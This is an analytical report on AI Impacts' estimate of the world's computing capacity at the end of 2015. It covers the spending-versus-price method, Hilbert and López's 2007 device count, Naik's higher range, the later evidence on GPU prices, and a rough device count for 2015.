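# AI Impacts' estimate of the world's computing capacity in 2015

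## Counts of the world's computing power before 2016

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, estimated in February 2016 that the world's computers together could perform between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 floating-point operations per second at the end of 2015. The group divided yearly spending on hardware by the price of computation, then raised the low end of its range to agree with a count of the world's machines for 2007 by the communication researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López.

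### Units

A floating-point operation is an arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A machine's speed in FLOP/s, which AI Impacts writes as FLOPS, is the number of these operations it can perform in a second. Many chips are far faster in single precision, where each number takes up 32 bits, than in double precision, where each takes up 64, so the same chip can have two very different speeds in FLOP/s. The TOP500 list of supercomputers uses the stricter standard of 64-bit operations, according to a Q&A at R&D World.

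Hilbert and López measured computing power in instructions per second (IPS), usually in millions (MIPS), rather than in FLOP/s. An instruction is any basic step a processor takes, such as moving a number from one place to another or comparing two numbers. Their MIPS figures are based on Dhrystone 1.1, a standard test program from the 1980s that contains no floating-point arithmetic. For convenience, AI Impacts treats one IPS as roughly one FLOP/s, which can be quite inaccurate for a particular chip.

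*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) states that there is no accepted theory of how to measure a computer's performance, and describes the choice of MIPS as "imposed upon us by the reality of available statistics". A machine's MIPS score depends on its architecture and on how fast it can take in and give out data, which favours some designs over others. But the rival SPEC tests changed every few years, which made them unsuitable for a long time series, and many people had recorded MIPS in the 1980s and 1990s.

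The distinction between installed capacity and capacity in use applies to all these estimates. Installed capacity is what every existing machine could do at full speed, "as if all computers ran all the time" (Hilbert 2014, *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by...*). Capacity in use is a small fraction of this, because most computers are idle for most of the day. The AI Impacts range refers to installed capacity.

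### Two ways to count

There are two ways to arrive at a world total, which Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, set side by side:

- capacity = number of devices × performance per device
- capacity = dollars spent × performance per dollar

The first method is a device count, which Hilbert and López used. They multiplied the number of each kind of machine in existence by its speed, then added up the results. For example, they estimated that about 3.4 billion mobile phones in 2007 had a combined capacity of 3.7 × 10^17 IPS, or around 110 MIPS per phone. The method requires sales figures and speeds for every kind of machine, including old ones still in use. They treated each year's stock as the accumulated purchases of earlier years, and gave each machine the performance of the year it was bought.

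Hilbert and López credit the spending method to James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru, who applied it to company servers in 2011. It needs far less information, since one figure for spending and one for price can replace thousands of product specifications, but it requires an assumption about how people spend. Short and colleagues assumed that companies buy server capacity in the most efficient way for their requirements. If buyers pay more than the assumed price for each unit of speed, the method overestimates the total. Hilbert and López thought the choice between the two methods depended mostly on which records exist.

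### The inventory for 1986–2007

About 300 of the more than 1,100 sources in Hilbert and López's inventory, which also covers storage and communication, concern computation. They include the TOP500 list for supercomputers and two hobbyist-scale collections of processor speeds by Roy Longbottom and John McCallum. Hilbert and López interpolated data for missing years and, to cover missing countries, built one profile for the rich countries of the OECD and another for all other countries.

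They divided computers into two groups. General-purpose computers are those a person can direct: personal computers, videogame consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers are chips that do a fixed job inside another device. In this group they counted digital signal processors (which convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players), the microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw the picture on a screen and do many simple calculations in parallel.

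They describe their general-purpose inventory as complete. The application-specific inventory is a sample, and they call it their least complete. They meant it only to show that these chips had more capacity than general-purpose machines, and three prominent kinds of chips were enough to show that.

For both groups together, they found 7.3 × 10^14 IPS in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. General-purpose machines supplied 41% of the total in 1986 and 3% in 2007. The researchers compared the general-purpose capacity in 2007, 6.4 × 10^18 IPS, with the nerve impulses of a single human brain. This smaller figure, about a thirtieth of the total, is probably the better starting point for estimating how much computing people could direct to tasks of their choosing in 2007.

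Hilbert and López published the general-purpose shares for 2007 in two pie charts. The capacities below are the installed shares multiplied by 6.4 × 10^18, except those for consoles and phones, which Hilbert and López reported directly.

| Device class | Share of installed capacity | Installed capacity (IPS) | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 4.2 × 10^18 | 52% |
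| Videogame consoles | 25% | 1.6 × 10^18 | 20% |
| Mobile phones and organisers | 6% | 3.7 × 10^17 | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 1.9 × 10^17 | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 1.9 × 10^16 | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 1.9 × 10^15 | 0% |

The last column is based on how many hours people use each kind of machine. Servers run about a third of the time, far more than home computers or consoles, so their share of used capacity is higher than their share of installed capacity. Over the two decades, use came to between 6% and 9% of installed general-purpose capacity. Even this is an overestimate, because it counts a computer as fully busy whenever someone is using it, and a PC showing a web page is doing very little. The overestimate is probably largest for phones. The paper gives no estimate of use for GPUs and the other application-specific chips.

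The figure in the supercomputer row differs from one that has circulated since 2014, when Vipul Naik compiled research notes on the world's computation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. His notes list supercomputers at 0.03% and pocket calculators at 0.3%, but the labels in the original chart follow the order of the legend, which reverses the two figures. Usage data also support the higher figure for supercomputers. Supercomputers supplied 4% of the capacity in use, and capacity in use was 5.8–9.1% of installed capacity, so supercomputers in use were equal to about 0.2–0.4% of all installed general-purpose capacity. Because a class of machine can't supply more than its installed capacity, 0.03% is too low by a factor of roughly ten.

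That slip makes no difference to the world total, but the treatment of GPUs matters a great deal. GPUs supplied 97% of the application-specific capacity in 2007, or about 1.8 × 10^20 IPS, some 94% of everything Hilbert and López counted. The industry rates GPUs in FLOP/s, not MIPS. Hilbert and López say in the second part of their 2012 article that they converted FLOP/s to MIPS, but their discussion of units gives no conversion factor. The details of the computation estimates are assigned to Section E of the roughly 300-page appendix, López and Hilbert (2012), *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity...*. This report uses the GPU figures without checking that conversion. If it overstated GPU capacity by a factor of two, the world total for 2007 would fall from 1.96 × 10^20 to about 1.0 × 10^20 IPS, and the lower bound that AI Impacts later took from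 it would fall too.

Growth also differed between the groups. From 1986 to 2007 general-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%. (The 58% in the summary of the 2011 paper is growth per person, as is the corresponding 83% for application-specific chips.) According to Hilbert, general-purpose growth rose from 47% a year in 1986–1993 to 82% in 1993–2000, then fell to 56% in 2000–2007, while application-specific growth rose from 70% to 87% to 101%. The application-specific growth came mostly from faster chips. In the final seven years the number of devices rose by 11% a year, while their average performance rose by 81%, mainly because of GPUs.

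By 2007, the largest part of the world's computing capacity was also the fastest-growing and the least reliably measured. Any projection from 2007 therefore depends heavily on uncertain measurements of that part.

### Naik's extrapolation to 2014

In notes from February 2014, Naik projected that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, would perform 10–1,000 zettaFLOPS (10^22–10^24 FLOP/s). He called this a "guesstimate", and the document includes a warning that nobody had independently vetted it. He put the computation actually taking place at a hundredth of full capacity, 10^20–10^22 FLOP/s, and remarked that running every computer at full capacity would have a prohibitive energy cost.

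He did not derive the full-capacity range step by step, but he did show a calculation for general-purpose machines. He took the 2007 figure of 6.4 × 10^18 IPS, noted that capacity doubled every 18 months, and concluded that the 2014 figure should be 15–50 times larger. That gives 1–3 × 10^20 IPS, near the bottom of his range for computation actually taking place. He left open how to convert MIPS into FLOP/s.

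Naik mistakenly describes the 6.4 × 10^18 figure as the number of computations per second that people's computers carried out in 2007, whereas Hilbert and López meant installed capacity. Anyone who follows Naik's reading and scales the figure up to estimate what the machines could do at full speed will count the idle time twice. It is unclear whether Naik did this, but his two ranges differ by a factor of 100, and he quotes the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil's view that people use only 0.1–1% of the capacity of home computers.

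His low end survives the mistake, because one can reach it by a cleaner route. Take the whole 2007 total of about 2 × 10^20 IPS and let it grow at the application-specific rate of 86% a year, on the ground that application-specific chips made up nearly all of it. Katja Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, thought growth close to that rate was the natural expectation for the same reason. Over seven years the total grows by a factor of 1.86^7, or about 77:

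2 × 10^20 × 77 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22

If one IPS is counted as one FLOP/s, this is just above Naik's lower bound of 10^22. Applying separate growth rates of 61% and 86% to the two groups hardly changes the result, since general-purpose machines contribute only about 2 × 10^20 by 2014. Using the most recent period's growth rate of 101% instead gives about 2.6 × 10^22.

Capacity would have had to grow 5,000-fold in seven years, more than tripling every year, to get from 2 × 10^20 to 10^24, the top of Naik's range. Neither group grew nearly that fast in any period Hilbert measured. A reasonable guess for early 2014, based on the inventory's trends, was a few times 10^22 at most, so the inventory did not support the upper part of Naik's range.

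Even 1.5 × 10^22 is ten times the highest figure AI Impacts would accept for the end of 2015, nearly two years later. The group rejected Naik's range because it judged that the world could not have paid for so much hardware. A new device count could have shown whether growth really had slowed so sharply after 2007, but Hilbert and López's published series for computation ends that year. The updates to 2014 that Hilbert lists under *Information & Communication Quantity* cover only storage and communication, and a further update to 2017 covers telecommunication.

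## How AI Impacts reached its estimate

### The affordability argument

AI Impacts began with a puzzle, which Grace (2016), in *Mysteries of global hardware*, set out three weeks after the group published its estimate. She tripled Naik's range of 10^22–10^24 FLOP/s to allow for two years of growth at about 85% a year. She then multiplied it by the lowest price of computation the group knew of, $3 per GFLOP/s (a GFLOP/s is a billion FLOP/s):

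3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s × $3 × 10^-9 per FLOP/s ≈ $10^14 to $10^16

The bank Credit Suisse estimated the world's wealth at about $2.5 × 10^14. On these figures, computers made up between 40% and 4,000% of that wealth.

Grace considered two ways the high figure could still be right. The first was that most of the world's computing was in very large projects that bought it unusually cheaply. But the group's price survey already covered supercomputers, and the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had cost about $5.51 per GFLOP/s, more than the cheapest chips of the kind it was built from. The second was that the wealth figure was wrong, but a comparison with the world's yearly income gave much the same result.

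AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* makes that second comparison. If hardware lasts three years, a price of $3 per GFLOP/s works out to $1 per GFLOP/s for each year of use. Maintaining the 10^22–10^24 FLOP/s in Naik's original range would cost $10^13–10^15 a year. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $8 × 10^13, so the world would have been spending 13% to 1,300% of its output on computers.

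The calculation is lenient in spreading the cost evenly over three years. If capacity had really grown at 86% a year, more than half of the stock would have been less than a year old, and even the low end would have cost about 20% of GWP in the latest year.

Although computers last much longer than three years, AI Impacts argued that the world could not have built up most of the stock slowly, because old machines make up only a small share of a stock that grows so fast. The world's entire computing capacity in 2007 came to between 0.02% and 2% of Naik's range.

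The argument depends on the price, which AI Impacts later came to doubt. At a tenth of that price, the low end of Naik's range would have cost 1.3% of GWP a year, which is plausible.

### From spending to capacity

The $3 figure comes from AI Impacts' April 2015 survey, described in *2015 FLOPS prices*. The researchers chose 22 machines that looked like good value. Six combinations of a GPU with a CPU (central processing unit, a computer's main processor) cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOP/s. CPUs alone cost between $11 and $354, and three years of rented computing cost about $160 even at a cheap provider. The survey used speeds from benchmark tests, which are lower than a chip's theoretical maximum. For CPUs and GPUs, it counted only the price of the processors.

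For spending, AI Impacts settled on a range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion in 2015. The rest of the derivation is short:

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending in 2015 | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Capacity this buys at $3 per GFLOP/s | 1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Three years of such purchases | 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| After a rough correction for errors | 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
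| After comparison with the 2007 count | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

The third row assumes that people bought as much computing capacity in 2013 and in 2014 as they did in 2015. They probably bought less, which lowers the total. This has an odd consequence, which AI Impacts pointed out: the faster the world's capacity is growing, the smaller the answer this method gives. The spending data fix the purchases of the latest year, and the calculation works backwards from there, so faster growth means smaller purchases in the earlier years. If purchases grow by a fraction g each year, then

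stock = latest year's purchases × (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)^2)

If yearly purchases of computing capacity don't grow, the stock is 3 times the latest year's purchases. It is 2.44 times if they grow by 25% a year, and 1.83 times if they grow by 86%. Purchases of capacity can grow even when spending is flat. If the price of computation falls by 20% a year, the same money buys 25% more capacity each year.

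A lot of hardware also costs more than $3 per GFLOP/s, which lowers the total further, probably by more than any other correction. If all the money had gone on the cheapest CPU in the survey, at $11 per GFLOP/s, the total would fall by a factor of 3.7. Most people also buy whole machines, not bare processors. The one complete server that AI Impacts checked cost about 36% more than its four processors ($30,000 against $22,000), and the gap is probably wider for a phone or a laptop, which needs a screen and a battery.

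Two other considerations raise the total. AI Impacts said it had no strong basis for assuming that hardware lasts three years, and it may last longer. If it lasted five years and purchases were equal each year, the stock would be two-thirds larger. Prices had also probably fallen somewhat since April 2015, so money spent later in the year bought more computing capacity than AI Impacts calculated.

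AI Impacts guessed that these considerations together should lower the estimate, "but probably by less than a factor of four in total". It divided the low end by four, to get 7.5 × 10^19, but left the high end unchanged, which makes the high end very generous. The world could have reached it only by spending $1.5 trillion a year, nearly all of it on the best-value chips, with no growth in purchases, or by keeping its machines for much longer than three years.

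Grace's post gives these totals in "FLOPS/year", but the unit should be FLOPS. If the totals were operations per year, all the world's computers together would be hundreds of times slower than Titan.

### What counts as hardware

The spending range is wide because the market figures behind it conflict. AI Impacts took several of them from Statista, a company that republishes market statistics. These were $418 billion for computing hardware in 2012, $987 billion for hardware in 2013 and $1,075 billion for hardware in 2015. For 2009, AI Impacts found a figure of $193 billion in a press release from Research and Markets, which sells market research, and one of 296 billion euros from Statista. It converted the euro figure to about $320 billion, but at the 2009 exchange rate (around $1.39 to the euro) it would be about $410 billion, more than double the Research and Markets figure. AI Impacts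 suspected that Statista was counting more kinds of goods, and said it was unclear why the 2012 and 2013 figures differed so much.

The jump between those two years is most likely due to a change of definition. In July 2012, THE Journal's *2012 Worldwide IT Spending To Top $3.6 Trillion* (2012) reported that the research firm Gartner forecast $420 billion in spending on computing hardware that year, almost the same as Statista's figure. Gartner counted telecom equipment separately, at another $377 billion. Statista's *Forecasted growth of worldwide information technology (IT) hardware spending* (2016) attributes the 2015 figure of $1,075 billion to a different firm, IDC, which counts telecom equipment as hardware. IDC estimated that the world spent $2.46 trillion on information technology in 2015. Roughly 40% of this went on hardware, and more than half of that was telecom hardware, including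 smartphones. This leaves at most about $500 billion for other hardware, which is not far from the 2012 figure.

Some of the money in these totals bought little or no computing. MarketLine's *IT Hardware Global Industry Almanac 2014-2023* (2019) gives a much narrower total of $272 billion in 2018, after growth of 0.5% a year since 2014, which implies about $270 billion in 2015. That total still includes printers, scanners, desk phones, network switches, smart cards and disk drives, while its list of products leaves out smartphones and games consoles, which do a great deal of computing. Gartner (2016) falls in between, with $823 billion in 2015, of which $653 billion was for devices (PCs, tablets, mobile phones and printers) and $170 billion for data centre systems.

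At $3 per GFLOP/s, three years of equal purchases provide one GFLOP/s of capacity for every dollar of yearly spending.

| Source | Spending in 2015 | What it includes | Capacity before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarketLine | about $270 billion | Computers, servers, storage, network equipment and printers | 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Gartner | $823 billion | PCs, tablets, phones, printers and data centre systems | 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
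| IDC | $1,075 billion | All hardware, including telecom equipment | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

None of the sources gives a figure as high as $1,500 billion, which is 40% above IDC's. Gartner's total is probably the best fit of the three, since it includes PCs, phones and servers but is narrower than IDC's. Applying AI Impacts' correction of up to a factor of four to Gartner's total gives about 2–8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the lower half of the published range.

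AI Impacts' estimate includes PCs, phones, consoles and servers only through total spending and the 2007 count. AI Impacts did not divide spending by type of machine or count any of the machines in use in 2015, so the estimate can't show how much of the world's capacity was in phones, for example, or in data centres.

### The 2007 count as a floor

The corrected low end of 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s is less than half of the 2 × 10^20 IPS that Hilbert and López had reached for 2007 by counting devices. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world's capacity had shrunk since then, so it raised the low end of its published range to match their count, though it acknowledged that the count might be too high.

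The low end of 2 × 10^20 is an awkward compromise. If the 2007 count is right, the 2015 total should be well above it, because people had spent eight years replacing old machines with faster ones. The figure then works as a lower limit but is too low as a best guess. If the count is unreliable, there is little reason to raise the low end at all.

Grace added a calculation on 11 March, after a reader of her post asked whether the 2007 figures would produce the same paradox as Naik's. The 2007 total equals 2 × 10^14 MIPS. Hardware cost roughly $5 per thousand MIPS that year, according to data in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014). At that price, the whole stock would have cost about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's GWP of $66 trillion. Spread over three years, this is about $330 billion a year, within the range of the market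 figures for 2009. The check is rough, since the prices seem to be for ordinary CPUs while most of the capacity was in GPUs, but the implied spending does not look unaffordable.

AI Impacts also calculated that its own range for 2015 corresponds to yearly spending of 0.3% to 1.9% of GWP, which Grace considered more plausible than the shares Naik's range implied. This is weaker support than it looks, because the 1.9% is the assumed $1.5 trillion of spending divided by $80 trillion of GWP, and would be the same whatever the price of computation.

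### The implied slowdown

If the range is right, the world's capacity in 2015 was 1 to 7.5 times what it was in 2007. AI Impacts treated this as nine years of growth, which gives 0% to 25% a year. Over the eight years from the end of 2007 to the end of 2015, the upper figure would be 29%. Either way, growth had fallen far below the 61% and 86% a year that Hilbert and López found for their two groups of computers.

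AI Impacts called changes this large "surprising to us" and was unsure what had caused them, if they were real. It suggested that the price of computation might have stopped falling so fast, as Moore's law (the long-running exponential improvement in chips) ended for prices. Alternatively, people might have spent less on hardware, for instance because additional computing no longer brought such large returns.

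The spending data don't support the second explanation very well. In the Research and Markets figures, the hardware market grew by 5.4% a year from 2005 to 2009. THE Journal reports growth in computing hardware of 7.4% in 2011 and a forecast of 3.4% for 2012. The sources for 2015 conflict. Gartner recorded a 5.8% fall in spending on devices and blamed the rising dollar for weak results that year, while Statista gives IDC's figure for hardware as a 7% rise. Spending growth may well have slowed, but it was already slow in the last years of Hilbert and López's count, when application-specific capacity was doubling every year, so a loss of a few percentage points in spending growth can't explain a fall from 86% to 25%.

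The two prices AI Impacts used imply that the cost of computation had almost stopped falling. If one IPS counts as one FLOP/s, a GFLOP/s cost about $5 in 2007 and $3 in 2015, a fall of only 6% a year. But Muehlhauser and Rieber, whose data supplied the 2007 price, found in May 2014 that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially, though they warned that the trend might slow.

Their latest data point is doubtful, however. AI Impacts noticed that it seemed to use a price of $48 for an Intel processor that had initially sold for $175. At $175, the chip would cost about $6 per thousand MIPS, no less than the 2007 figure. This fits the idea that CPU prices had stalled, but the CPU data can't show whether GPU prices had too. If GPUs were much cheaper than $3 per GFLOP/s by 2015, most of the slowdown could be an error in the estimate.

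## Later evidence on the 2015 figure

### The contradiction over price

AI Impacts' range for 2015 depends on its price of $3 per GFLOP/s, and within three years the group had found evidence against that price. The price came from its April 2015 survey, which used existing benchmark results for six GPU-CPU pairs, several of which had a chip in common. AI Impacts included the CPU's price because people always used GPUs with a CPU. The benchmarks were LINPACK, in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations, and DGEMM, in which it multiplies large tables of numbers. The group used whichever result it could find, guessing that the two benchmarks' results differ by about 10%.

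On 18 January 2018, AI Impacts republished the survey with a note at the top acknowledging that other records of hardware from 2015 and earlier implied prices had been below $1 since 2008. The group wrote that "something confusing has happened with these sources of data" and that it had not resolved the problem. It knew the measurements were not entirely comparable, but didn't expect this to make such a large difference.

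The lower prices came from an assessment in late 2017, for which AI Impacts collected launch prices and theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia. A theoretical peak is a calculation from a chip's specifications, roughly its clock speed multiplied by the number of operations it can do in each tick of the clock. Nobody has to run a program to get it. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), which the group has revised since it first appeared, puts the price in November 2017 at between $0.03 and $3. The range covers several different things:

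| Hardware | Kind of speed | Price per GFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and CPU pairs, April 2015 | Measured | $3.22–4.17 |
| GPUs alone, November 2017 | Single-precision peak | $0.03–0.30 |
| GPUs alone, November 2017 | Double-precision peak | $0.30–0.80 |
| Top supercomputers, 2017 | Measured | $2.94 |

AI Impacts thought the peak speeds could be anything from somewhat optimistic to ten times too high. It didn't believe GPUs had become 10 to 100 times cheaper in two years, so it attributed the gap to "error and noise".

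A more specific explanation is that the two sets of prices refer to different precisions. DGEMM uses double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, and LINPACK normally does too. GPU makers had little reason to make their chips fast at it, because graphics rarely needs it. Many of the GPUs in the 2017 assessment were up to 32 times slower in double precision than in single precision, or didn't support it at all.

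Nvidia's GeForce GTX 970, a popular gaming card, shows how much the choice between single and double precision matters. Nvidia launched it in September 2014 at $329, with a peak of 3,494 GFLOP/s in single precision and 109 in double. That is $0.09 per GFLOP/s in single precision and $3.02 in double. Three other Nvidia cards on sale by April 2015 (the GTX 960, GTX 980 and Titan X) cost between $2.76 and $5.20 per GFLOP/s in double precision, close to what AI Impacts found for its six pairs.

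The match isn't proof, because AI Impacts' write-up doesn't name the six pairs. Its prices also include a CPU and use measured speeds, both of which should make them higher than prices for a card alone at peak speed. Some GPUs were also much better at double precision, as the 2017 range of $0.30–0.80 implies. But that range is for a GPU alone at peak speed, and the price per GFLOP/s for a complete pair running a real program could easily be several times higher. The supercomputers, which owners test in double precision, still cost about $3 per GFLOP/s in 2017.

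In 2015, $3 per GFLOP/s was probably a fair price for double precision but far too high for single precision. A GTX 970 with a $175 Intel processor cost about $0.14 per GFLOP/s at the card's single-precision peak. If real programs reached only a tenth of that peak, the cost would be $1.40 per GFLOP/s.

### The 2016 sum at lower prices

Because the 2016 calculation divides spending by price, a lower price raises the answer in proportion. Here is the same sum, with three years of equal purchases and none of the later corrections:

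| Price per GFLOP/s | Spending of $300 billion a year | Spending of $1,500 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| $1 | 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| $0.10 | 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| $0.03 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s |

At $0.10, the result is already in the range of 10^22–10^24 FLOP/s that Naik suggested for 2014 and AI Impacts rejected as unaffordable. If computation really cost so little, affordability doesn't rule out the low end of that range.

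But these results are far too high, because most of the money wasn't spent on the cheapest GPUs, and a lot of it went on phones. In *The energy and carbon footprint of the global ICT and E&M sectors*, Malmodin and Lundén (2018) put smartphone shipments in 2015 at 1.43 billion. In a later article, they valued that market at about $400 billion, more than PCs, tablets and televisions combined. That money also paid for screens, batteries, cameras and radios, not just processors.

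Graphics cards were a much smaller market. Robert Dow of Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks graphics hardware, reported in *High-end add-in boards shipments increased in 2015, while all else declined* that makers sold 50 million separate graphics cards in 2015, of which only 5.9 million were "enthusiast" models. If all 50 million had cost as much as a GTX 970, buyers would have spent about $16 billion, which is 5% of AI Impacts' lowest figure for hardware spending and 1% of its highest. Three years of such spending at $0.10 per GFLOP/s would buy about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, well inside the published range.

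The $0.03 price is also too low for 2015. It was the lowest launch price AI Impacts had found by 2017, about a third of the GTX 970's. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reports that the group still couldn't find a cheaper card for single precision, even after offering a $20 reward on Facebook.

The 2016 sum therefore contains two large errors that partly cancel, at least if the aim is to measure peak single-precision performance. AI Impacts set the price of GPU computation too high, but assumed that people spent nearly all their hardware money at that price.

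### Prices and the apparent slowdown

The price problem also affects the slowdown that puzzled AI Impacts, because the apparent fall from $5 in 2007 to $3 in 2015 compares different kinds of hardware. The 2007 price is for ordinary processors and comes from a series that Muehlhauser and Rieber built by adding data from sites such as CPU-World to an older set by Koh and Magee. The 2015 price is for GPUs paired with CPUs, probably in double precision. The 2007 price is now hard to check because, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the raw data are not currently available.

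Comparing GPUs with GPUs makes more sense. AI Impacts found that the lowest launch price of single-precision computation fell by about 17% a year from late 2007 to the start of 2020. At that rate, computation becomes 4.4 times cheaper over eight years, whereas the mismatched prices implied that it became only 1.7 times cheaper.

Even so, this doesn't imply a return to the 86% annual growth that Hilbert and López measured for application-specific chips. If spending is flat, a price that falls by 17% a year lets people buy 20% more capacity each year. If spending grows by 5% a year, they can buy about 27% more, which is near the top of the growth rates implied by AI Impacts' range. In a 2017 assessment, the group likewise found that GPU prices were taking 10–16 years to fall tenfold, whereas the price of computation had fallen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century.

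Dow reports that sales of separate graphics cards fell from a high of 63 per hundred desktop PCs in early 2008 to 37 per hundred at the end of 2015. Many buyers made do with the graphics circuits inside their CPU. Capacity could have grown faster if people had moved their spending from CPUs to GPUs, but separate card sales moved in the opposite direction, so some of the slowdown was probably real.

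AI Impacts now opens the page with a warning that its contents "may have been inaccurate in 2015" because of new information that the group hasn't yet taken into account. The group doesn't say what the information is. It is probably the contradiction over prices, since the estimate depends on the $3 price and the group had publicly questioned that price by January 2018, but this is an inference.

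### A device count for 2015

Counting devices avoids the price problem. The count below is this report's own calculation and is incomplete. It covers PCs, separate graphics cards, servers and the largest supercomputers, because both the number of machines and a usable speed are available for these classes. The count is meant to use peak single-precision speeds, but suitable figures are available only for the graphics cards. For the other machines it uses measured or very rough speeds, so the low total is probably an underestimate.

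**PCs.** Malmodin and Lundén estimated that people were using 970 million laptops and 730 million desktops in mid-2015. The low total uses 15.7 GFLOP/s per PC, the figure AI Impacts cites for an Intel Core i5-4430 desktop processor in the DGEMM test. Many PCs in use were older and slower than that processor, but the figure is a double-precision test result, which is well below a single-precision peak. The high total uses 100 GFLOP/s per PC, the top of the range Naik gave for a cutting-edge home computer in 2014. Both figures are meant to cover only the CPU, so that graphics cards aren't counted twice.

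Makers shipped 65 million graphics cards in 2013 and 94 million over the next two years. Dow divides the 94 million into 44 million for 2014 and 50 million for 2015, while De Maesschalck (2016), in *AMD gained marketshare from NVIDIA in Q4 2015*, reports the same firm's figures as 50 million for 2014 and 44 million for 2015. The second version fits better with the decline Dow describes, but the three-year total is 159 million either way. The count assumes that all of these cards were still in use and that no older ones were.

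Of the 159 million, 8.8 million were enthusiast cards from 2014 and 2015. Both totals count each of these at 3,494 GFLOP/s, the speed of a GTX 970. The low total leaves out the other 150 million because many were cheap cards of unknown speed. The high total counts each of them at 1,572 GFLOP/s, Nvidia's rating for the $159 GTX 950. This probably overstates their speed.

Malmodin and Lundén report that about 45 million servers were in use. AI Impacts cites tests in which a large server rented from Amazon reached 46 to 199 GFLOP/s, depending on the task.

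In November 2015, the 500 fastest supercomputers had a combined measured speed of 420 million GFLOP/s in double precision, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2015).

| Class | Units | GFLOP/s per unit | Low total (FLOP/s) | High total (FLOP/s) | Sources for units and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC processors | 1.7 billion | 15.7–100 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^20 | Malmodin and Lundén; AI Impacts and Naik |
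| Enthusiast graphics cards | 8.8 million | 3,494 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^19 | Dow; Nvidia's rating |
| Other graphics cards | 150 million | 0–1,572 | Left out | 2.4 × 10^20 | Dow; Nvidia's rating |
| Servers | 45 million | 46–199 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 9.0 × 10^18 | Malmodin and Lundén; AI Impacts |
| TOP500 supercomputers | 500 | 840,000 on average | 4.2 × 10^17 | 4.2 × 10^17 | TOP500 |
| **Total** | | | **6 × 10^19** | **4.5 × 10^20** | |

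Servers and supercomputers hardly affect the result. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a newsletter article on computing in 2023, gives a guess of 500 GFLOP/s in double precision for a cloud server. Even at that speed, the servers of 2015 would total only 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The server or graphics card figures may also include some of the supercomputers' parts, but the overlap is too small to matter.

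The missing device classes matter much more. Malmodin and Lundén counted 3.7 billion smartphones, 700 million tablets and 250 million games consoles in use, and many PCs had graphics circuits built into the CPU. None of the sources gives a suitable speed for these. Every 100 GFLOP/s in the average phone would add 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s to the total, and every 1,000 GFLOP/s in the average console would add 2.5 × 10^20.

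If every PC had built-in graphics, the missing classes of hardware total about 6.4 billion devices. These would need to average roughly 170–230 GFLOP/s each to bring the world total up to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the top of AI Impacts' range, which seems possible. To reach 10^22 FLOP/s, the bottom of Naik's range, they would need to average about 1,500 GFLOP/s. That doesn't seem possible, because the typical phone or laptop would have to be nearly as fast as a GTX 950. The device count is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' range, and perhaps with a somewhat higher figure, but it makes Naik's range very unlikely.

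GPU sales and speeds also cast doubt on the 2007 count that AI Impacts used as a floor. Hilbert and López attributed about 1.8 × 10^20 IPS to GPUs in that year. The Radeon HD 2900 XT, a top card that AMD launched in May 2007, had a single-precision peak of 475 GFLOP/s, and the slowest cards in the same series had a peak of 42 GFLOP/s. If one IPS equals one FLOP/s, reaching the 2007 total would have taken about 380 million cards as fast as the HD 2900 XT. Makers have never sold that many cards in a year. Dow puts the peak at 114 million, in 1999, and most cards in use in 2007 were much slower than AMD's best. Including built-in graphics could raise the number of GPUs but not their average speed. Hilbert and López probably counted each GPU operation as several instructions, or overestimated GPU speeds in some other way. Either would make growth after 2007 look slower than it was.

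### The 2023 count of GPUs and TPUs

AI Impacts has not redone its estimate for 2015. In its warning, it instead refers readers to its *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which covers only GPUs and TPUs (tensor processing units, chips that Google designs for machine learning). Their estimated total capacity is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41–7.77 × 10^21.

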